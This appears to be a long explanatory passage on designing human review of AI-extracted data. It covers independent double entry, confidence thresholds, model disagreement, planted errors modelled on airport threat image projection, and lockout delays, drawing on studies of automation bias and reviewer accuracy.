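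A second person also helps less when both make many errors. In a randomized trial, *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (2023), 100 postgraduate students extracted data on side effects from drug trials and trials of other treatments. At first, their data contained errors for 64.7% of the drug trials and 59.9% of the others. After double-checking, these rates fell to 44.9% and 39.5%. Independent errors alone would produce similar rates, since two people who each get 64.7% of the trials wrong would both be wrong on about 42% of them by chance.

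Error rates this high may be unusual, but 3% is often too low an estimate. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a meta-analysis, found between 70 and 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields when people extracted data from medical records. A team should measure how accurate the first entry is before paying for a second.

### Person and machine as the two extractors

In *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health professionals typed in every questionnaire, and software without a language model separately read the marks on the scanned forms. The two versions differed on 2.67% of the answers in the first comparison. Staff settled each disagreement by checking the paper form.

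*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) uses the same order for data from research papers. People extracted 2,507 comparisons between computational methods before GPT-4 looked for supporting evidence and checked the numbers. A person settled any disagreement. Manso and colleagues chose this "manual-first, LLM-second" order to avoid automation bias.

Entering the value first protects the person from the model's influence, but a model that sees the person's answer may still be influenced by it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers asked a model to review data that people had already extracted. The model found no major errors and few minor ones. It also suggested 38 extra excerpts, eight of which the researchers thought might add value. The human work may have been good, or the model may have approved it too readily,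 as checkers tend to do when they see the existing answer. Having the model extract the data from scratch would avoid this ambiguity.

Systematic reviews are an obvious place to use a model as the second extractor, because two people often extract the same data already. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers and errors in 5.2% of the model's data. These figures are encouraging for an old model, but they don't show how often it repeats a person's mistakes. A second extractor that is wrong on 5% of the values is very useful if the person gets those values right, but much less so otherwise.

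Studies can miss this overlap because of how they score accuracy. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for comparing a team of two people with a team that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. An adjudicator will go back to the trial reports only where the teams disagree, so nobody will find an error that both teams made. Checking 300 of the values the teams agree on would help. If none were wrong, the error rate among all such values would probably be below 1%.

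Replacing both people with models saves more time but makes shared errors harder to rule out, as Gun's study of loan covenants showed. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review that used two language-model judges, explicitly does not count them as two independent human extractors. That seems right, especially if both judges use the same prompt and selected passages.

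Having a person enter values independently also catches values that the software missed. With Levy and colleagues' pre-filled medical notes, people captured roughly 337 of 384 concepts. If they had instead started with blank notes and then seen the concepts that only the software had found, the total would have been about 354. They would have kept the 80 or so concepts they found that the software had missed, and accepted nearly all of the 276 it had labelled correctly. Nobody has tested this sequence on those notes, and it would take longer than either method alone.

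### Hiding the answer until the reviewer commits

A simpler design needs only one person. The screen hides the extracted value until the reviewer enters their own, then shows both and lets the reviewer choose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a similar design with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs. In the first, they chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they are meant to make people think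 before following the AI.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped, but people still did much worse than those without an AI. People who chose first answered without help, so many of them presumably picked the right ingredient and then changed their answer. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than a delay.

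Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing designs (57%) and with immediate suggestions (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so people must have done slightly worse with the forcing designs when it was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. On a review screen, the same pattern would mean that reviewers catch more errors but also reject more correct values.

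Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The dislike seems mild on average. On a five-point scale, people rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95, compared with 2.64 for immediate suggestions. Their willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for immediate suggestions, a difference that isn't statistically significant. But people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

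The dislike may come partly from the effort involved. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. Still, people can recognize the value of a laborious method. In *Subjective Evaluation of Data Checking Techniques*, 48 students rated double entry as more accurate and reliable than visual checking or reading aloud.

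More recent experiments support hiding the answer but raise doubts about who should settle a disagreement. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers and 76% of the online workers' answers were also wrong. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on these questions.

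In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered visual reasoning puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. In 206 cases where the two answers differed, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, and it covers only 27 people. The result suggests that answering first helps people reject a wrong machine value but can also make them keep their own mistake.

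Sending mismatches to a second person avoids both problems. That person should see both values beside the source, with no label showing which came from the machine. If a team can't spare a second person, the software should at least keep the reviewer's first entry. Otherwise, a reviewer with 2,000 fields to check can type 0 in each one to reveal the machine's answer and then accept it, and the log will show no mismatches.

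When the software compares the reviewer's entry with the machine's, it should treat "4 March 2026" and "2026-03-04" as the same date, or reviewers will spend time settling differences in format. Reviewers also have to enter the unit as well as the number, so that the software doesn't count 533 tonnes and 533 kilograms as a match.

### The cost of a second entry

Entering each value before seeing the machine's answer uses up much of the time that extraction software is supposed to save. The staff in Gallifant and colleagues' study worked much faster with the AI's answers filled in. If they had to extract everything by hand first, the AI would save no time, and somebody would still have to resolve the mismatches between their answers and the AI's.

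Entering the value first adds less time when the value is short and hard to find, because typing a number takes only a few seconds. A reviewer who properly looks up the 2020 Scope 3 figure has already done most of the work. Software can shorten the search by opening the right page without marking a cell, but the reviewer then depends on the machine's choice of page. The method suits long text fields less well, because typing them takes time and small differences in wording would cause constant mismatches.

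Few teams need a second entry for every field. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines that used double entry for children in the core trial and single entry for the other participants. Mathes and colleagues similarly suggest independent extraction for the outcomes that determine a systematic review's conclusions. If independent entry takes 45% longer than visual checking, as in Maxim and colleagues' experiment, using it for a tenth of the fields adds only 4.5% to the total time, assuming all fields are equally demanding.

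Another option is to have one person independently enter a random sample of 300 values and a second person settle any mismatches with the machine's values. This gives the team an estimate of the machine's error rate that isn't influenced by the machine's answers. If the machine got 12 of the 300 wrong, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%. Checking a sample won't correct errors outside it, but it can show whether the rest of the data need more checking.

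Even if a second entry takes little work, it may not be worthwhile when the data are only used to calculate averages. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced errors in four trials of a treatment for intestinal worms but had little effect on the trials' conclusions. A single error matters more when each value is used on its own, as when a supplier invoices €111.60 and receives €11.16.

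## Choosing which values a person checks

Few teams have time to check every value, so software often picks the ones a person sees. It can choose them by confidence score, arithmetic rules, disagreement between models or type of field, and it can add a random sample. Whatever the method, some values go straight into the database and the rest go to a reviewer, and both groups will contain errors.

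### Where a confidence score comes from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and give each token a probability. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses these probabilities when reading old land registers for government offices in Bangladesh. A field's confidence is the lowest probability of any token in it. When one correct and one wrong field are picked at random, the correct one has the higher confidence 92% to 97% of the time, depending on the kind of field. On index pages, the probability of the first token alone was little better than chance at telling correct fields from wrong ones, because the misread digit often comes later in the number.

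Legibility also helps predict which values are wrong. In *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), the OCR software's confidence in the area around a value predicted errors slightly better than the language model's token probabilities did. Legibility can't help catch an error like 869, Jelmoli's figure for the wrong year, because the number is clearly printed, but token probabilities might if the model gave substantial probability to the figures in both columns.

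### A threshold of 0.99

Each index page in the land registers has a record number and a list of plots. If every field on a page scores at least 0.99, the page gets a quick check, and otherwise it gets a full review. These are the results on villages the model had not seen in training, with some counts worked out from the reported percentages:

| | Pages | Wrong pages | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
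| All index pages | 5,117 | 675 | 13% |
| Every field at 0.99 or above | 2,702 | 19 | 0.7% |
| Sent to full review | 2,415 | 656 | 27% |

If the office accepted the high-confidence pages without review, it would halve the queue but let 19 wrong pages into the database. The share of wrong pages in the queue would double, which should help reviewers stay alert.

In practice, a reviewer still looks at the high-confidence pages. The screen shows the values in large type beside the scan, and the reviewer either confirms them with one key or opens the full editor. Only one of these pages in 142 is wrong, so this is the kind of work in which people stop noticing errors. By the break-even formula, a reviewer who caught 75% of the errors but introduced errors into 1% of the correct pages would leave this group worse than before. The actual rate of introduced errors is probably well below 1%, because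 reviewers have to open the editor to change anything. Munim and colleagues didn't measure whether people come to confirm these pages without looking.

The full-review queue could easily leave more errors than the threshold lets through. If reviewers missed a quarter of the 656 wrong pages, 164 would remain, and no threshold could remove them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore argues for choosing the threshold by the errors left after review, including the reviewers' own. The land-record operators seem to have missed a smaller share of errors. In a timing study, about eight of 60 index drafts would have been wrong before checking, and 59 were right afterwards.

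The researchers had picked 0.99 after seeing some of the test pages, so they also tried thresholds chosen using only other villages. The lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on those villages was 0.965. It accepted 70.2% of the test pages, and 98.7% of those were right. That was nearly 900 more pages than 0.99 accepted, and about 28 of the added pages were wrong. The error rate was therefore roughly 3% among the added pages, compared with 1.3% among all the accepted pages.

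*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for invoices and forms. It uses held-out documents to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted fields below a chosen limit, with a chosen level of confidence. Such a guarantee holds only if new documents resemble the held-out ones. In five of Munim and colleagues' 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the accepted pages were right, with a low of 96.0%. Some of this may be chance, since three of the five had fewer than 60 accepted pages. The researchers recommend setting a stricter threshold for each new village and auditing the pages that get only a quick check.

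On index pages, most of the time saved came from having a draft, and the confidence threshold added little. Operators processed these pages 3.3 times as fast as typing them when they did a quick check, and 2.9 times as fast when they did a full review. The difference was larger on longer records, at 4.7 and 1.9 times, though the high-confidence pages were probably also easier.

### Confident mistakes

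Other confidence scores let through far more errors. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, extracted 804 results from reports of cancer trials. Their software labelled 741 of them as high confidence, and 71 of those were wrong. Of the 63 with medium or low confidence, 43 were wrong. A reviewer who checked only those 63 would not have seen 62% of the errors.

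The labels depended on whether a value stayed the same over several rounds of extraction and correction, so a mistake that the models repeated every time looked reliable. Ren and colleagues also flag confident values that come from poor-quality images or from trials with several conflicting publications. These two conditions covered 50 of the 71 confident errors. With both kinds of flag, 783 of the 804 results would be right if reviewers corrected every flagged error. The amount of extra checking depends on how many correct values carry the same flags.

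When extraction software labels a value as reliable, that label needs testing before anyone uses it to skip checks. *TASCopilot* (2026), a system for neutron-scattering research, marked 268 extracted facts as "supported". Reviewers judged 186 of them correct, and another 27 had the right value but an unsound citation.

### Rules and outside records

Arithmetic rules, like the sums on the door-handle invoice, don't need a confidence score. When a sum fails, any number in the row could be wrong, so the reviewer should see all of them.

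Failing a validation rule is stronger evidence that extracted values are wrong than passing it is that they are right. If the machine mistakenly takes every emissions figure, including the total, from the 2019 column, the figures will still add up. Munim and colleagues' system sensibly gives low-confidence pages a full review even when they have no warnings, and a warning, such as a duplicate plot number, can also trigger one.

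A match with a separate record is a better reason to skip a check. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements. It received about 80,000 applications, averaging eleven documents each. A model reads the invoices, and software compares the results with what the applicant entered. The reviewer sees "No Verification Needed" if the amounts match and "Manual Check" if they differ, such as when the applicant claims €1,323 and the invoice shows €1,254. A false claim would get through only if the model misread the invoice as exactly the amount claimed.

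In a test of 200 samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of the field checks, and 88% of the outputs were accurate. Marques and colleagues describe most of the errors as minor or easy to spot. In actual use, productivity rose by only about 20%. Reviewers had other work to do on each application, about a tenth of the documents were in formats the software couldn't handle, and some reviewers lost confidence in the tool after seeing it make mistakes.

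### When models disagree, and when they share a mistake

Software can also run two or more models and send a person only the fields where the models differ, which keeps the queue short. *EviSearch* (2026), which fills in tables of clinical trial results, sends an average of 15.6% of cells to review. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a project on historical directories, two groups of reviewers settled disagreements on 12.4% and 14.4% of the fields, and a final reviewer then corrected 7.2%.

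Fields on which everything agrees can still be wrong, as Gun's loan covenants showed. The directory project checked 60 such fields at random and found no errors. That is encouraging, but the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean some 600 wrong values among the 12,600 that the final reviewer didn't correct.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors. The questions were largely multiple-choice, where two models can easily match by chance, so the rate may be lower for amounts and dates.

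Song tested models as reviewers on 150 errors planted in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. But this mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The mixed pair still missed over 40% of the errors, though newer models may find more.

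Asking a model whether an existing value is right seems especially risky. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* describes a test in which a model checked human-extracted data with deliberately added errors. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells affected by swapped rows and columns, and cited page numbers to support the wrong values. Extracting the data a second time from scratch avoids this failure.

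### Sending difficult fields to people

Some types of field are harder for machines than others. Li and colleagues found that machine extraction from ultrasound reports was correct for 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, but for 80.0% of free text and 77.3% of categories. They suggest using rules to check dates and numbers, and sending the fields that need interpretation to a person.

Reviewers also find these category errors the hardest to detect. Beck and colleagues' online workers detected 82% of digit errors but only 31% of definition errors. At those rates, review would cut the errors in 1,000 numbers from 73 to 13, but the errors in 1,000 categories only from 227 to 157. A trained person, like the research assistant in the ultrasound study, should do much better, but there is little benefit in sending a category to someone who doesn't know its definition.

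The division also saves little work. Of the 185 fields in the ultrasound form, 157 were categories and 19 were free text, so only about eight could go without human review. Choosing which documents to review, rather than which fields, might help more. The model's accuracy fell below 65% on a few reports, usually because of unusual formatting or many negative and conditional findings. A reviewer used to occasional mistakes may not expect a report in which a third of the fields are wrong.

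Different fields may also need different thresholds. In the longer land records, the owners' names and addresses run to about 150 characters, and only 0.6% of these entries reached the 0.99 threshold. A single threshold for the whole record would therefore send almost every record to full review. Without the owners' details, 51.1% of the records passed, and 98.9% of those were right.

### A simulation with perfect reviewers

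*Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, a poster by Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues at ISPOR Europe 2026, reports 98.2% accuracy with 75.2% less effort than manual extraction. Their software used a separate confidence threshold for each field. Of 272 test fields, it accepted 116 automatically, sent 154 to a person and hid two values so that the person would enter them from scratch. Of the accepted values, 95.7% were right, so five were wrong.

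Five errors in 272 fields is an accuracy of 98.2%. The simulated person made no mistakes, because the researchers behind the poster replayed old extraction tasks and assumed perfect human correction.

The effort figures reveal how many errors the person had to catch. Typing a value counted as 1 unit of effort, confirming a correct one as 0.25, and checking and correcting a wrong one as 1.25. The average was 0.248 units per field. With *w* for the number of wrong values among the 154,

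0.248 × 272 = 2 + 0.25 × 154 + *w*

This gives *w* ≈ 27. The reported saving over checking every field implies 33 wrong values in total. The table replaces the perfect reviewer with two imperfect ones. One catches 83% of errors, like the median participant in Levy and colleagues' study, and the other catches two-thirds, like Beck and colleagues' online workers. Both also change 1% of the correct values they check to wrong ones.

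| Reviewer | Wrong values left | Accuracy | Accuracy if the reviewer checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 98.2% | 100% |
| Catches 83% | 11 | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Catches two-thirds | 15 | 94.4% | 95.1% |

With reviewers who miss errors at realistic rates, the result is two to four percentage points worse than the poster's headline figure. But automatic acceptance also reduces accuracy less than in the simulation, because a person who checked all 272 fields would miss some of the same errors. These are rough estimates from a small test, and the detection rates come from other tasks.

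The effort score improves when the reviewer misses errors, because nobody spends time correcting them. A reviewer who misses nine of the 27 errors raises the saving from 75.2% to about 78.5%, leaving false rejections aside. Most of the saving comes from pre-filling the values rather than from the thresholds. By the poster's weights, checking every pre-filled value would take 63% less effort than typing them all.

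### Marking doubtful values on the screen

The screen can show every value and mark the doubtful ones, instead of hiding the confident ones. Levy and colleagues tried this with one small group. Labels with low confidence had an exclamation mark on a red background, and the others had a star. The symbols made no noticeable difference to how often people changed wrong labels. One participant admitted to paying little attention to them.

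Ignoring the warnings was reasonable because most were false alarms. Labels with an exclamation mark, the warning, were right 70% of the time, and labels with a star were right 90% of the time. About a third of the labels had the warning, so someone who checked only those would have seen about 60% of the errors.

More specific warnings may work better. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people reviewed long AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate. Each person could check only five statements. One screen labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. The other, U-Lens, listed doubtful details in order of priority, with a reason for each doubt and a suggested way to check it.

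| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct content, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

People wasted far fewer checks when U-Lens showed them where to look, but the difference in how well they judged whether the statement was true wasn't statistically significant. That judgement should be easier for extracted values, because the source is at hand.

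Marking uncertainty can also lead people to agree with an AI more often or check its answers less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. When the screen shaded individual words by the model's uncertainty, people agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% when it showed no uncertainty, but their accuracy didn't improve. Another version gave a score for each step of the argument, and people who saw it opened fewer links and ran fewer web searches. The versions differed in how they calculated and displayed uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the results. The researchers suspect that overconfident scores are one reason accuracy didn't rise.

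People may assume that unmarked content is safe. Six of the 18 participants in the U-Lens study worried about fragmented reading or narrowed attention, and one said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". The study didn't measure how many errors people missed in unmarked content. On a review screen, the problem would be worst for values that the machine left out, since an empty field may have no confidence score and a "not reported" with a high score gets no warning.

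If reviewers are supposed to check everything, marking some values gives them an excuse to skip the rest. It seems more honest to leave the unmarked values out of the queue, record them as unreviewed, and check a random sample of them, including empty fields.

### Sampling the values nobody checks

A random sample is the only one of these methods that can show how many errors the others miss. It has to be fairly large, because good software leaves few errors to find. At the 0.7% error rate of the high-confidence land-record pages, an auditor would need to read about 425 pages for a 95% chance of finding at least one page with an error.

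Small samples are weak evidence of accuracy. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 values with the lowest confidence and agreed with the model on 35. They also agreed with it on all 24 values in a random sample. Agreement should be lower for low-confidence values, as it was here, but 24 correct values can't rule out an error rate of 10%. The experts were also confirming the model's answers, so they may have overlooked some mistakes. The estimate would be fairer if people entered the sampled values without seeing the model's answers.

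### What clinical trials learned from checking less

People who run clinical trials have long had to choose which values to check. In source data verification, monitors compare a trial's database with patients' hospital records, which can take up to 30% of the trial's budget. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of COVID-19 treatments that did no source data verification while it was enrolling patients. Instead, staff filled in a short daily checklist, some hospitals transferred laboratory results automatically, and a central team watched for problems.

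After the trial closed, a government funder insisted on verification. Monitors checked 340,532 fields from 333 of the 1,111 patients and changed 1,234 fields (0.36%). This took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 per changed field. The changes moved the recovery dates of nine patients and added two unrecorded medical events, a heart attack and a gastrointestinal bleed. Investigators attributed neither event to a trial drug, and the changes didn't alter the conclusions about any treatment.

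The 0.36% error rate is imprecise because the monitors may have missed errors too and the patients weren't a random sample. But when errors are that rare, even careful checking can do harm. A checker who catches three-quarters of them must wrongly change fewer than about 0.27% of the correct values to improve the data overall.

This supports getting the data right at the start, but it is a weak argument for not checking the output of extraction software that gets 12% of its values wrong, as in Nowak and colleagues' test. Risk-based monitoring is more transferable. Trials that use it concentrate on the most important data and on hospitals that make more mistakes. In the COVID-19 trial, error rates ranged from 0.0% to 1.2% between hospitals, and from 0.4% on the daily form to 1.3% on the health history form.

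Choosing which extracted values a person checks means weighing the chance of an error against the harm it would do. Suppose a supplier's bank account number has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and an error would lose the whole €10,000 payment. Accepting the number unchecked would lose €50 on average. A street name with a 20% chance of being misspelled can wait if the misspelling would be harmless.

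## Planted errors, delays and feedback

Reviewers have to check values carefully all day, however the team chooses which values they see. To help them stay careful, the team can put wrong values into the queue on purpose, make reviewers wait before they confirm a value, or give them feedback and regular breaks. Planting errors also lets the team measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which it can't get from an ordinary log.

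### How to plant an error

A *planted error* is a wrong value that the team adds to the queue while keeping the right one on file. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales cite a 1964 remark that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

To plant errors, the team starts with values that people have already confirmed by independent entry. The software stores each correct value separately and changes only the copy on the screen. After the review, the software writes the stored value to the database, whatever the reviewer decided. Before releasing a batch, the team checks that the number of restored values equals the number of planted errors.

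Planted errors should resemble the software's own mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on company accounts, used an out-of-date figure, a year-to-date figure in place of a quarterly one, another company's figure, transposed digits and a ratio with the wrong numerator. Errors found in a random audit are a better source than errors reviewers have already caught, which leave out the kinds they miss. Each planted error also needs a matching source link. If the planted value is 869, the link should highlight a printed 869, or reviewers will learn to look for missing links.

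If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 percentage points either way. For a single error type with 50 planted errors and the same detection rate, the margin is about 12 points. Both margins are too narrow if a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses.

The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers corrected 30 real errors in a batch and their detection rate is 75%, the batch probably had about 40 errors, so about 10 are left. If real errors are harder to spot than planted ones and reviewers catch only 60% of them, about 20 are left.

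### Planted threats at airports

The longest experience with planted errors comes from airport security. At many airports, the X-ray system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection. Hofer and Schwaninger report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners see a message when they have found or missed a planted threat, or raised an alarm about a bag without one.

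Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added threats to 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many planted images it takes to judge one person. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. If *r* is the reliability with a given number of images, then with *k* times as many

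new reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Doubling the number raises reliability to 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before scores have consequences for an individual, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. If 2% of values were planted errors, a reviewer of extracted data would have to check at least 8,000 values to reach it. A team can therefore assess its review process well before it has enough data to rank individual reviewers fairly.

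Security screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they found real objects. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to smuggle weapons or fake bombs through security. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the object. But screeners found a smaller share of the real objects (79%) than of the planted ones. So a data reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors probably catches fewer than 90% of real ones.

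Some threats planted in X-ray baggage images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items or seemed to pass through one of them. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing them would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A planted number is easier to disguise than a planted threat if it has the usual number of decimal places and a working link.

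Repetition may be a bigger problem. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its planted images each year, and screeners found more of them over time. The screeners may have become more skilled or just recognized the images, so a reviewer should never see the same planted error twice.

### Whether planted errors improve detection

Planted errors also make errors more common, which should make reviewers more willing to reject a value. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched pictures for a rare letter T or O among similar shapes. In one of the four experiments, 81 students searched 150 ordinary pictures with and without 50 planted targets mixed in, four-fifths of them one letter and a fifth the other.

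| Targets found in the ordinary pictures | Nothing planted | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted seldom | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The improvement for the seldom-planted letter wasn't statistically significant. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a similar result, in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags didn't help people find a rare gun. A team that plants only misread digits should therefore expect little improvement in detecting wrong units.

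False alarms stayed below 2% in Becker and colleagues' experiment, but the letters were easy to tell apart. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* used fuzzy spots that imitated tumours, and planted enough to raise their prevalence from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Only 13 people did the initial screening with planted targets.

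These experiments also planted far more targets than a working team could. Becker and colleagues added one for every three ordinary pictures, while the airport added one for about every 35 bags. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, people's reluctance to report a target shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that held for small changes, planting errors in 2% of the queue would shift reluctance by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so planting errors at that rate is mainly useful for measuring detection.

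Designers can also concentrate the planted targets in short bursts. In a baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. Adding ten bursts of 40 bags, with targets in half the bags and feedback on every bag, lowered the miss rate to its level when targets were common, but false alarms rose. The effect of a burst also fades within a few dozen bags, and ten bursts add 40% more bags to search.

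### Objections to deceiving reviewers

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting mistakes in many kinds of AI output, and compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send their staff. They warn that planted mistakes could do real harm, make employees anxious, teach them to reject good output, or drive them to AI tools that nobody monitors. To address these risks, they suggest safeguards such as a risk assessment beforehand and a debriefing afterwards. Where a mistake would be too dangerous, such as in nuclear command, they would plant it only in a separate training environment.

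Harm is easier to prevent in data review than in most of their examples, because the software can hold a batch until it has replaced every planted value with the original. It must also keep planted values out of live payments, alerts and any other system that reads the data before release.

To protect reviewers' trust, the team should tell them that the queue contains planted errors, but not where they are. The airport screeners and the people in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* knew about the monitoring. The warning may make reviewers more careful than usual, which is fine if the planting is permanent but makes the results misleading if it lasts only a week. To discourage reviewers from rejecting everything suspicious, the team should also include values it knows to be correct and report false rejections alongside missed errors.

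The time reviewers spend on planted errors depends on the field. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent 54 seconds on a wrong emissions figure, and at that rate 200 planted errors would take three hours to review. Checking took 2.3 seconds per pair of numbers in Tu and colleagues' experiment, which would bring the total to under eight minutes. Preparing the errors will often take longer than checking them.

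ICO's *Human review*, an audit guide from the British data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to make sure that human review is meaningful.

### Making the reviewer wait

A *lockout* disables the "confirm" button for a few seconds, in the hope that people will use the time to check. In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) tested lockouts with 33 students, who each copied 240 six-digit numbers. After a student typed a number, the software moved it to a second box for checking. In 16 cases, it secretly swapped two of the middle digits during the move.

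| Lockout | Swapped digits corrected | Own typing errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 51% |
| 3 seconds | 62% | 85% |
| 6 seconds | 65% | 77% |

A three-second delay nearly doubled the share of swaps that students corrected, and extending it to six seconds added almost nothing. Each group had only ten or eleven students, but the difference between some delay and none is large.

The students in the laboratory sat in a cubicle with nothing else to do. Gould and colleagues then ran the task online with 202 people, each with a fixed lockout of between 0 and 10 seconds. Longer lockouts again led to fewer missed swaps, but lockout length accounted for only 3% of the variation, compared with 13% in the laboratory. Of the 195 people in the analysis, 49 caught none of the eight swaps and 37 caught all of them.

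Many people, 91 in all, switched to another window or tab during lockouts, for a total of 880 switches. Longer lockouts led to more switching. The researchers' model predicts about two switches per person over 80 numbers with a three-second lockout, and about ten with a nine-second one. The model doesn't include glances at a phone. Gould and colleagues blame the switching for the weaker benefit, which is plausible, but they didn't show that the people who switched were the ones who missed the errors. Longer lockouts also made people more frustrated.

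For extracted data, a lockout of two or three seconds seems worth testing if the value and its source are already side by side. A reviewer who compares them needs about that long anyway, so the delay mostly affects reviewers who skip the comparison. Over 2,000 values, a three-second lockout adds at most 100 minutes. A lockout makes less sense when the reviewer has to search a long report. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that longer search times alone don't reduce misses in difficult searches.

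### Training with errors and feedback

Experiencing a machine's failure can protect people against the next one, as it did with Manzey and colleagues' diagnostic aid. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that this protection covers only the same kind of failure. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, early wrong suggestions had no such effect, even after the researchers excluded people who gave the same answer every time, but nobody told the participants that they were wrong.

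A training set should contain every type of error, including wrongly empty fields. As soon as trainees miss an error, they should see the right value in its source, along with an explanation if it is a definition error. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, planted targets without feedback helped only with the letter that appeared often. With feedback, people also improved somewhat on the less common letter.

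Feedback on every value might do harm. When nearly all the values are right, reviewers mostly learn from it that accepting was correct. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is why the bias towards "absent" was larger in experiments with feedback on every trial. Summaries after each block of trials had no clear effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

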